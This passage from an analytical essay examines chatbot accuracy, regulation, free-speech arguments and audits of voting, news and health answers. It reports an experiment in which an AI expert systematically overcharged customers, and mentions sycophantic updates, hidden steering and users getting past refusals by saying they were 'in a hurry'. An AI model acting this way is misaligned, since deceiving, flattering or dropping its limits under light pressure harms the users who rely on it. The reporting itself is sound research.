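The rules on reporting incidents have high thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident involves harm such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a violation of fundamental rights. California's law concerns catastrophic risks, loss of control over a model and theft of the model itself. A chatbot could give thousands of people the wrong tax rule without the error having to be reported under either law. The DSA's audits cover more of everyday use, but they examine whether the company has met its duties under that law, and the auditor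 does not have to grade any of the chatbot's answers.

A narrower California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts will be easy to compare between companies but hard to interpret without knowing how many users needed a referral and did not get one.

Regulators can also demand information without waiting for a new law. The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions, and in 2025 it used this power to ask seven chatbot companies about child safety, data and how they make money. Sayyed suggests using it again to find out what companies promise, what consumers expect and whether hidden steering happens. The commission could ask for error rates by subject in the same order.

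## The view that competition and free speech protect users better than rules

Ordering a provider to publish its error rates is still regulation, even if the provider remains free to answer as it likes. Some legal scholars and free-market groups think that providers would improve their chatbots without such orders, because users who get bad answers can switch to a competitor. They add that in the United States the Constitution largely prevents the government from regulating what chatbots write.

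### How rivals are supposed to correct each other

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues in detail for relying on competition, starting with the history of earlier media. When radio was new, American politicians feared that it would distort people's beliefs and damage democracy. The Federal Communications Commission later adopted the "fairness doctrine", which required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present opposing views. It dropped the doctrine in 1987, reasoning that the growing number of stations gave the public enough variety. In 2018 it also dropped most of its rules on how internet providers treat traffic, keeping only a duty of transparency. Zhang concludes that officials tend to exaggerate the dangers of new media and impose rules that competition later makes unnecessary.

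The history gives this view only limited support. The fairness doctrine dealt with a shortage of channels, which new channels could end, but having more chatbots does not make a drug dose easier to check. The net neutrality rules are also a poor example. The FCC restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025 because the agency lacked legal authority, not because competition had made them unnecessary.

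"Inter-informational competition" is Zhang's term for rivalry among sources of information. Chatbots compete with each other, and users can switch between them easily. In a study of 14.2 million people who used search engines, half changed engines at least once within a single session, and Zhang expects chatbot users to switch just as readily. Chatbots also compete with newspapers, websites and television, which users can consult to confirm or refute a chatbot's answer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, traffic to unreliable websites rose, but most people still got their news from established outlets.

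Zhang thinks competition can protect all users even if only some of them are careful, because a provider that loses its careful customers has a reason to improve the product for everyone. On this view, even heavy reliance on one chatbot is not a problem, since people become loyal to a brand because it is good, and the careful ones will leave if it gets worse.

Some of the evidence that users are careful is weaker than it looks. Zhang cites an experiment in which people were more likely to reject a news headline if they thought AI had written it, whether it was true or false. They were more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

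### Which rules Zhang rejects and allows

Zhang judges any rule by whether it achieves something that competition cannot. A rule that fails this test can do harm, because start-ups are less able than large companies to pay for compliance. The market then becomes more concentrated, which leads to calls for stricter rules. Studies of the EU's data protection law found that it had increased concentration in this way.

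| Measure | Zhang's view | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on false or harmful output | Mostly rejects | Providers would refuse too many questions; bans on hate speech and deepfakes may be justified |
| A licence before launch | Rejects | It would keep out newcomers and protect the largest companies |
| Compulsory cleaning of training text | Rejects | It is too costly, and providers already have reasons to do it |
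| A duty to act on users' complaints | Rejects | Many complaints would be vague, and retraining a model is expensive |
| Transparency | Allows | Users must be able to understand the information and experts to verify it |
| Hidden marks that identify AI content | Allows for images, audio and video | Readers can check text against other sources |
| Audits | Allows | Auditors would check compliance with the few remaining rules, not whether answers are accurate |
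| Liability | Allows | There must be real harm and a precaution worth its cost |
| Measures against monopoly | Allows in principle | Rivalry must remain strong enough to reward quality |

Zhang also accepts regulation of privacy and copyright, since users may be happy to receive other people's secrets or a free copy of a newspaper article.

The objection to complaint duties rests partly on a comparison with copyright law, which requires websites to remove pirated works after a complaint. A pirated film is public, whereas a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. Zhang reasons that a false answer does little harm to society if the user is critical or does not spread it. This may be true of a rumour, but a false answer about a paracetamol dose can injure the person who asked even if nobody else sees it.

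Zhang would have courts decide liability by comparing the cost of an extra precaution with the harm it prevents, using a formula named after Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case. Users would bear the remaining risk if the company had warned them, as with hot coffee from McDonald's. The coffee comparison is awkward because in 1994 an American jury found McDonald's mostly responsible for a customer's burns.

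The audits would be of limited use for credence goods. An auditor could verify error rates if the transparency rules required providers to publish them, but nobody would have to check any answers if the rules required only a description of the training text and the company's safety measures.

### The free speech argument

In July 2026 the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, sent comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on the agency's proposal to treat hidden steering as deception. ICLE argued that the First Amendment protects both the companies that build chatbots and the people who use them.

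ICLE regards a provider's choices of training data, training methods and permitted answers as editorial judgement, like a newspaper's decision about what to print. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that governments interfere with protected speech when they try to change the mix of views in a social media feed. Lower courts have given similar protection to search engines. In 2003 one court described Google's rankings as opinions about the importance of websites, and in 2014 another dismissed a lawsuit accusing Baidu of leaving pro-democracy material out of its results.

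Users also have a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has applied to books, advertisements, video games and social media. They have this right whether or not a machine can have rights. A government that forbade people to read what a chatbot wrote about abortion would be censoring them, even if it allowed them to speak.

The First Amendment protects some false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving the Medal of Honor. Four justices held that falsehood alone does not remove protection, and that the government must meet a very strict test before it punishes a lie. Two others agreed with the result but would have applied a milder test. ICLE infers that the FTC could not treat an inaccurate answer as an injury in itself, and that the usual remedy for false speech is more speech.

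ICLE would keep providers subject to consumer law. The FTC could still act against specific false claims in advertising, such as an invented error rate. But ICLE, like Sayyed, doubts that a slogan such as "truth-seeking" is a definite promise, especially when the terms of service warn of errors. Its position would preserve rules against fraud, defamation and false advertising but leave little room for a general duty of truthfulness.

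The editorial argument fits a provider that trains its chatbot to favour one side in politics, which is an editorial choice even if users dislike it. It fits less well when a model invents a pension rule, because the provider has not chosen to say anything about pensions. Claiming authorship can also expose a provider to liability. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, and therefore outside the immunity that Section 230 gives for other people's content. The Munich court likewise treated an AI summary as Google's own statement.

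### What American courts have said about chatbots

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment bars such claims in any medium.

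On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused. The company had compared its chatbot with media that courts already protect, but in her view it had not explained how the chatbot resembled them. She wrote that it had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they were, leaving the question open for later in the case. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to a report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website.

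The ruling is therefore less hostile to providers than the headlines suggested. It is also a weak precedent, because it comes from a trial court and the case later settled. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a decision before trial. FIRE, a free speech organisation, filed a brief supporting the company and considers the judge's analysis cursory. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the worry that, without free speech protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders.

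No later ruling seems to have settled the matter. In October 2026 it was still being argued in a federal lawsuit against OpenAI by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In August a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it, as Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports with strong disapproval. The case concerned online platforms, but the ruling could matter for chatbots. If other courts agree, comparing chatbots to feeds, as ICLE does, will give chatbots less protection than ICLE expects.

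*Moody* is less helpful to ICLE than it first appears. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose separate opinion ICLE cites, asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a company lets a language model decide what counts as hateful.

Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide what chatbots may write. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants courts to hold the companies responsible for the harm they cause. These positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because newspapers have free speech and still pay damages for libel. At a discussion in Congress transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both extremes and said that some of what developers do to build a chatbot is expressive. Under that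 approach, a rule against concealed commissions would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but a rule about how to describe abortion probably would not.

### Quality that users cannot see

Companies compete on what customers notice. Zhang accepts this and argues that competition protects users if critical users can recognise when answers get worse. Zhang thinks they can, and that they would find it easier to tell a good chatbot from a bad one than a good search ranking from a bad one.

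This is plausible for prose or computer code. It is much less so for medicine, where the typical answers from Copilot and Gemini about cancer drugs were equally accurate and only their averages differed. In the best example of market discipline in ICLE's comments, Google suspended Gemini's ability to draw people in February 2024 after users ridiculed its historically inaccurate pictures. Anybody could see what was wrong with those pictures and share them, but an error in a pension rule is much harder to spot.

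*AI as a Credence Good* analyses how two firms choose between a cheap model and a reliable one when only some users can recognise reliability. The firms then compete on price, but users also differ in which interface they prefer, so neither firm can win every user by charging slightly less. Each user gains $v$ from the reliable model's lower error rate but loses $\ell$ because it is slower. The reliable model also costs the firm an extra $c$ per user to run, plus a fixed amount to develop.

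A firm with the reliable model can buy a certificate, which is always truthful. Only a share $\lambda$ of users can understand the evidence of reliability, and spending more on certification raises that share. The other users give reliability no weight when they choose, although they benefit from it afterwards. Leaving aside the fixed cost and the cost of the certificate, the reliable model gives its firm an advantage only if

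$$\lambda v > \ell + c,$$

while serving a user with it creates a net benefit for society whenever $v > \ell + c$.

Suppose a more reliable model makes fewer errors, which is worth £10 to each user, but its delay costs the user £1 and its extra computing costs the firm £3. Society then gains £6 for each person who uses it, but the firm benefits only if more than 40% of users recognise the improvement. If 20% do, the perceived benefit averages £2 per user, which is less than the £4 combined cost of delay and computing. The firm earns more by copying its rival, so both sell the cheaper, less reliable model. Whether some critical users are enough, as Zhang claims, therefore depends on how many there are.

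Disclosure has limits because the market can fail even when every certificate is honest, if too few people can use the information. Clearer certificates help by raising $\lambda$. Liability works without any help from users. If the cheap model's errors cost its provider an extra £3 per user in damages, the right-hand side falls to £1 and the reliable model has an advantage once more than 10% of users recognise it. A minimum standard would also work, but it would remove cheap models from uses where errors hardly matter.

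The assumption that everyone else ignores reliability is a strong one, since many people will pay a little more for a company they have heard is careful, even if they could not interpret a test report. The firms also choose only once, so neither can build a reputation. The researchers defend this by arguing that reputations form slowly when customers cannot tell whether they were served well. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ or the other quantities for real chatbots.

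### Experiments with AI advisers

Erlei's *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* tested a related question with real people and money. Four experts competed for four customers. Each customer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the experts could see which. A solution was worth 10 points to the customer, and a customer who stayed away got 1.6. A treatment that cost the expert 2 points solved only small problems, while one that cost 6 solved both. Each expert posted a price for each treatment, and customers saw all the prices before choosing.

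Erlei compared three sets of rules. Under the first, experts could provide either treatment and charge either price. Under the second, customers could see which treatment they received, so experts had to charge the matching price. Under the third, which Erlei calls liability, experts had to solve the customer's problem but could still overcharge. People played the experts in some markets, and in others the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet played them, with instructions to earn as much as possible for the person it represented.

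The table covers human experts and the AI without extra training data. Efficiency is the group's income as a share of the most it could have earned. The customers' share is calculated from Erlei's averages and includes what customers received for staying away.

| Rule | Experts | Efficiency | Customers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human | 61% | 70% |
| None | AI | 37% | 41% |
| Treatment visible | Human | 65% | 73% |
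| Treatment visible | AI | 39% | 56% |
| Liability | Human | 84% | 66% |
| Liability | AI | 84% | 38% |

Without rules, the AI experts posted prices of 3 and 5, always gave the cheap treatment and always charged 5. Customers had a 50% chance of receiving 10 points, so after paying they gained nothing on average and would have done better to stay away. Even so, 44% came, compared with 66% when the experts were human. The human experts were more honest than their incentives required, although about 30% planned to cheat at least one customer.

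Liability brought customers back and made the AI market as efficient as the human one, but the AI experts kept most of the gain by charging high prices. Only one version of the AI, which had received data from simulated markets, charged less under liability, and its customers did better than those of human experts.

In a further experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the AI, and most did. Some could also choose its goal, such as maximising their own income or the combined income of expert and customer. When customers could not see the goal and no other rules applied, 53% of these experts chose a selfish AI, which charged less. When customers could see it, only 11% did, and the share choosing an AI that served both sides rose from 20% to 58%. Efficiency reached 74%, compared with about 52% when the goals were hidden.

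This last result is the study's best evidence for competition, because customers punished selfish experts as soon as they could identify them. It also shows why experts may not disclose their AI's goals voluntarily. Experts earned the most, 1.9 points each, when every AI was selfish and customers did not know it. When experts chose the goals and customers saw them, experts earned 1.5 points, and customers earned 2.9 instead of 1.2.

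The comparison with real chatbots has limits. Each market lasted one round, so no expert could lose future business by cheating. The AI was a single 2024 model instructed to be selfish, so its behavior resembled hidden steering more than honest error. The experimenter guaranteed that the disclosed goals were true. Liability also always worked, whereas real victims trace few of their losses to a provider.

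### Whether outsiders can make quality visible

Supporters of competition can reply that users can rely on reviewers, professional buyers, published benchmarks and other chatbots to judge quality, much as drivers who cannot test brakes themselves rely on car magazines. In the 2026 model, these sources raise $\lambda$ without a regulator.

A benchmark helps if its questions resemble those people ask and its scoring reflects what matters to them. If it gives no credit for "I don't know," competition for the top score encourages guessing. Zhang praises Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two answers and vote for the better one. The votes help measure style and usefulness, but voters may be unable to tell whether an answer about drug interactions is correct. In 2025 Meta ranked highly on the site with a special version of a model that it had tuned to please voters.

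Professional buyers can check more than individual users can. A hospital or law firm can have its own experts grade several hundred answers before it signs a contract, and providers have reason to compete for its business. Members of the public benefit from this testing if they get the same model with the same settings. They benefit less if the provider gives free users a weaker model or adds advertising to the free version, because professional buyers will not have tested those changes.

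Reviewers also have to be paid. Anyone can use a published result without contributing to its cost, so private testers will produce fewer results than the public would find worthwhile. Hidden steering is especially expensive to find without the provider's contracts or instructions. The transparency rules that Zhang accepts would help, so the reply works best with some regulation in place.

The easiest way for users to check a chatbot's answer is to ask a second chatbot, but this helps less if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each gives a wrong answer to 500 of 10,000 questions. If their errors are unrelated, the second chatbot will be right on about 475 of the 500 questions that the first gets wrong, and the user will see that the answers disagree. The user will not know which chatbot is right, because there will be about as many disagreements in which the first is correct. Now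 suppose that 300 of the errors have a common cause and produce the same wrong answer. The second chatbot can then expose at most 200 of the first one's 500 errors, and its agreement on the other 300 will make the user more confident in a wrong answer.

Comparing two chatbots' answers works best for catching invented details, because models tend to invent different ones. It also helps detect answers skewed by a commission that only one provider receives. It fails when both chatbots draw on the same planted page, or when two apps with different names use the same underlying model. It also fails for the woman who did not mention her retirement, because she will leave out the same fact when she asks again.

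When all competing chatbots share a fault, users have no better product to switch to. A company that corrected the fault could still win customers, but only if they noticed and liked the change. Competition is least likely to correct flattery, because many users enjoy it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it, after people complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. Users who had tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, and a milder version might never have drawn a complaint.

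## How much harm unchecked answers cause

The case for liability, licensing or a duty of truthfulness, rather than relying on competition, is stronger if bad answers damage people's health or savings than if they mostly waste a few minutes or a few pounds. Nobody has a reliable count of these harms, partly because many victims never notice them.

### Looking for harm that victims do not notice

A regulator has five main places to look, and each has its own blind spots.

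| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | How often answers to chosen questions are wrong | What people really ask, and what they do with the answer |
| Surveys | Losses that people remember and blame on a chatbot | Losses they never noticed or blamed on something else |
| Incident databases | New or severe kinds of harm | How common a harm is, and harm that builds up slowly |
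| Court records | Losses that somebody traced, with evidence that both sides have tested | Small losses, private settlements and losses with no legal remedy |
| Providers' logs | What people really ask, and how often | What happened after the conversation |

Audits and logs can reveal errors that no user has noticed. The other methods, including the databases behind the 499 incidents described earlier, depend on somebody realising that something went wrong, as do complaints on social media. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots and found that users complained most about unreliable performance. Those complaints would not include wrong answers that users believed, such as a wrong answer about tax.

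Invented cases in court filings are probably caught far more often than invented advice to a tenant at home, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every case the other side cites.

Providers can use their logs to measure how often people ask each kind of question. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic said that about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 included requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. But Anthropic chose the category, and the figure does not cover questions about deadlines or polling places, where a wrong answer can keep someone from voting.

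Combining these methods would help a regulator estimate the actual harm more accurately. It could take a graded sample of medical conversations, like the one described earlier for transparency reports, and ask the users, with their consent, what they did next. Poison centres and tax offices could ask people where they got the advice that led to their problem. No published study seems to have done this on a large scale, so most of the evidence comes from audits and surveys.

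### Voting questions

Chatbot answers about voting rules are easy to audit because each question has an official answer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American public radio network NPR, describes a test that was still running just before the November midterms. The consultancy Dewey Square Group was putting real voter questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

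In October, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance by causing them to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. One of Claude's answers gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

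Anthropic replied that part of the research used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

NPR tested whether five chatbots would tell New Yorkers whom to vote for, with a reporter posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. OpenAI objected that the experiment was set up to produce a particular response and did not represent normal use. The test therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots recommend candidates in normal use, but it still shows that users can easily get around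 the refusals.

A larger audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. In June 2026 the researchers put 20 questions about each of ten US states to six models, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions. The researchers first wrote complete reference answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible faults in the models' answers, and seven analysts graded each answer.

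In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 did best in English with 89%, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and twice gave the wrong date for election day. The other five questions about each state contained false or misleading claims, such as rumours about voting machines. In English, no model endorsed these claims more than 4% of the time.

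The researchers describe the 12% as answers that could seriously mislead a voter. This figure may be too low, because it excludes answers they graded as incomplete, meaning that a voter who followed them could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. Including those answers would raise the figure to 29%. But the researchers chose states with recent or disputed rule changes, so the national rate is probably lower. They also asked each question only once, from an account with no history. Real users may get different answers, and Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying this problem.

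How a study defines failure can change the result even more than the choice of questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed if bias and poor choice of sources also counted.

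Accuracy has probably improved since the previous national election. In a 2024 test reported in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One model told Californians that they could vote by text message. The questions and graders differed from those of 2026, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), an August audit by an American pro-democracy group, also found that answers had become more accurate, but many were still incomplete and did not direct voters to official sources.

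### News and search summaries

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest tests of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

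The 20% figure is more relevant to users than the 45% figure. A missing credit mainly hurts the broadcaster, and broadcasters did the grading. The BBC's results had improved somewhat since its own test earlier that year. The study does not seem to have been repeated with newer models, since *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026.

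Many more people see AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. The start-up Oumi tested them for the *New York Times* in October 2025 and again in February 2026, each time running 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google upgraded the underlying model. But the answers became harder to check, because the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not confirm rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

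Oumi calculated that Google gives "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour", a figure quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would produce about 51 million wrong answers. This seems to assume that every search produces an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews for only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches, although the share rose to 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. At 13.7%, the estimate falls to about 7 million an hour. This still assumes that everyday searches are as hard as the test questions, which OpenAI chose because they were difficult for its earlier models.

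Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages it cited. Of these claims, 4.1% conflicted with their sources and another 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the combined 11% measures how well users can check the answers, not how often the answers are wrong.

### Health answers

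The most detailed recent health audit also concerns AI Overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google on 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations published by OpenAI. For each conversation, doctors listed what a good answer should include and avoid. An answer might gain seven points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viruses, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, graded the answers. In a check on 3,000 examples, it agreed with doctors slightly better than they agreed with each other.

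The doctors' criteria included a general check for false statements for 861 of the overviews, and 93.4% of these passed. For 2,065 overviews, doctors had named at least one specific wrong or dangerous claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made such a claim. Among those that had also passed the general check, 28% did. A regulator who asked graders only whether an answer contained errors would have missed many of the dangerous answers.

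Doctors listed dangers where they expected them, so the 22.2% is not an error rate for all health questions. It amounts to about 458 overviews, or 13% of all those graded, and some of the rest may have contained errors that no doctor had anticipated. Google did better on emergencies, failing to give a suitable referral for about 21 of the 413 questions that called for urgent care.

Most of the faults were omissions. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and the overviews earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness. These scores are partly unfair to Google because the doctors had written their criteria for longer replies. But the voting audits also found many incomplete answers, and *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement. As chatbots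 make fewer false statements, more of the remaining harm may come from omissions, which are harder for users to notice.

The audit also weakens the case for relying on citations. After correcting for errors by their checking software, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported about 57% of the statements that cited them. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and those without sources scored about as well as those with them. Requiring citations to support the text would make answers easier to check but might not make them more accurate.

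There is less evidence about money and law. Digital Watch's *AI search tools put to the test in UK study* describes a test of five tools with 40 questions on finance, law, health and consumer rights. Errors and incomplete advice were widespread, and some answers promoted questionable services. Perplexity did best and ChatGPT came near the bottom, but 40 questions are too few to rank tools of similar quality.

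### Why an error rate is not a harm rate

An error harms the user only if the user acts on it and loses something as a result. If $N$ people each receive an answer, the number harmed is

$$H = N \times e \times a \times l,$$

where $e$ is the share of answers that are misleading, $a$ is the share of misled users who act on the answer, and $l$ is the share of those who then lose something.

Suppose a million voters each ask a chatbot one question about how to vote. If 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, as in the test that NPR reported, 59,000 people receive such an answer. If half of them act on it and a tenth of those lose their vote, 2,950 people lose their vote. That is about 0.3% of those who asked, although 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated.

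The half who acted on the answer and the tenth of those who lost their vote are guesses. If the shares were 80% and 30%, 14,160 people would lose their vote, almost five times as many. The two shares that audits do not measure therefore matter as much as the one they do. Surveys give some hints about how many people act on an answer. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Trials in which people use chatbots to make medical decisions give better evidence, and the next section covers them.

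Wrong answers also differ in how much harm they cause. Almost everyone who overpays tax on a pension because of a wrong answer loses money. Many people who take a wrong dose will be unharmed, while a few may be seriously injured. A regulator that ranked subjects by error rate alone could spend its time on trivia questions and neglect a rare error about warfarin.

### People who say they were harmed

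Surveys measure the harm people report rather than chatbot errors. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators, commissioned a survey of 4,000 people in January 2025. DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025) reports that 11% of users who had experienced problems with AI tools said that they or others had been harmed.

About 8% of the users surveyed seem to have reported harm, although the report's text implies about 3%. The text says that 70% of users had noticed no problems. This appears to be a mistake, because the survey asked 1,433 of the 2,037 users about harm, which implies that 70% had noticed problems. The harms included fraud, offensive language and getting caught using AI for university work, so even the 8% figure does not measure how many people were hurt by false answers.

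The survey also suggests why so few cases reach a court or a regulator. Only 6% of respondents had ever sought compensation, an apology or a change to the tool. Of the others, 12% had needed to but did not know how, and a further 10% had needed to but did not think it was possible. Hidden advertising was noticed by 7% of users, by their own account, but surveys cannot measure how many others missed it.

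In August 2026, the price-comparison company Uswitch announced a much larger figure, saying that wrong advice from chatbots had harmed more than five million people in Britain. The figure came from a poll of 2,000 adults that the research firm Opinium carried out for the company in July. Only the 837 respondents who had asked a chatbot for personal advice answered whether one had ever given them wrong advice that "caused a real problem", and 23% said yes. Scaled up to the whole adult population, those who said yes represent about 5.4 million people.

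The question was about "a real problem", which was described as harm in the announcement. The most common problem was embarrassment or upset, at 30%, followed by financial losses at 25%, health scares at 24% and damaged relationships at 21%. These add up to 100%, so respondents apparently chose one each, and excluding those who chose embarrassment or upset would reduce the total to about 3.8 million. A health scare does not necessarily involve an injury either. The question also included the word "ever", which covers all the years people have used chatbots, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people have such problems each year.

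The sample is large enough for the main figure, which has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 million either way, but much too small for details such as the claim that 1.3 million people lost money. That claim rests on about 48 respondents, and the company did not say how much they lost. The poll's figures could also be too low, since people could not report bad advice that they still believed. The poll is reasonable evidence that bad experiences are common among people who ask chatbots for advice, but not that five million people suffered serious harm.

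### What people would have used instead

Measuring harm also requires comparing chatbots with what people would have done without them. Someone who gets the wrong voting deadline from a chatbot might have found the same wrong date on a website, or might never have looked. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, made this point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), adding that most voters will not spend hours in a county office researching their options. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended a search engine, but said AI tools had become increasingly accurate.

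NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the answers that six chatbots and four search engines gave in July 2026 to 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. Reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to write two questions about each of 15 stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

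The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than the search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results left it unchallenged more often. The comparison favored search engines, because a page of results passed if it had one relevant link that did not just repeat the falsehood, even if a user would not have clicked on it. Google replied that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context. The experiment covered only planted stories that fact-checkers had already investigated, so chatbots may do worse on newer ones.

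The harm from chatbot answers depends less on the answers themselves than on what people learn from them. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes randomised trials that tested this learning in 2,858 people. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of the subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. Both groups came to believe more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. The sessions were short and took place in one country, and the models are now old.

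These results make it doubtful that chatbots leave people worse informed about politics than search engines do. They are weaker evidence about medicine and money. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited slightly less authoritative pages than ordinary search results, but did not test whether people who read the ordinary results would have reached better conclusions. Oumi did not compare its findings with ordinary search.

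Chatbots could make fewer errors than other sources of information and still do more harm if people trust them more. Suppose 8% of people who use a search engine find misleading information and 40% of those act on it, so 3.2% of all users are misled and act on it. If a chatbot gives misleading information to 6% of its users and 60% of those act on it, the share is 3.6%. An audit of error rates would rank the chatbot first, even though a larger share of its users act on misleading information.

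Some people who ask a chatbot for advice would otherwise ask a professional. In the Uswitch poll, 38% of adults said they would definitely or possibly use a chatbot's advice instead of a family doctor's, and 39% said the same about a solicitor's. Others, such as many people who cannot afford a lawyer, would otherwise get no advice. A wrong answer may leave the first group worse off than if they had not used the chatbot, while the second group might have made the same mistake by guessing.

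### Harm to public knowledge

Wachter and colleagues worry most about the combined effect of many slightly wrong or one-sided answers on what a society knows, which is also the hardest harm to measure. More people are now exposed to this harm. The Reuters Institute's annual survey found that the share of people using chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, and *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports an even higher share in the UK. Trust in news fell to 37% in the 2026 survey, its lowest level since 2015, but many things other than chatbots could have caused the fall.

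The best evidence concerns harm to the websites that produce the knowledge these answers draw on. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Another study they cite estimates that the overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Publishers that rely on advertising lose money when fewer people visit, and Wikipedia may lose future editors.

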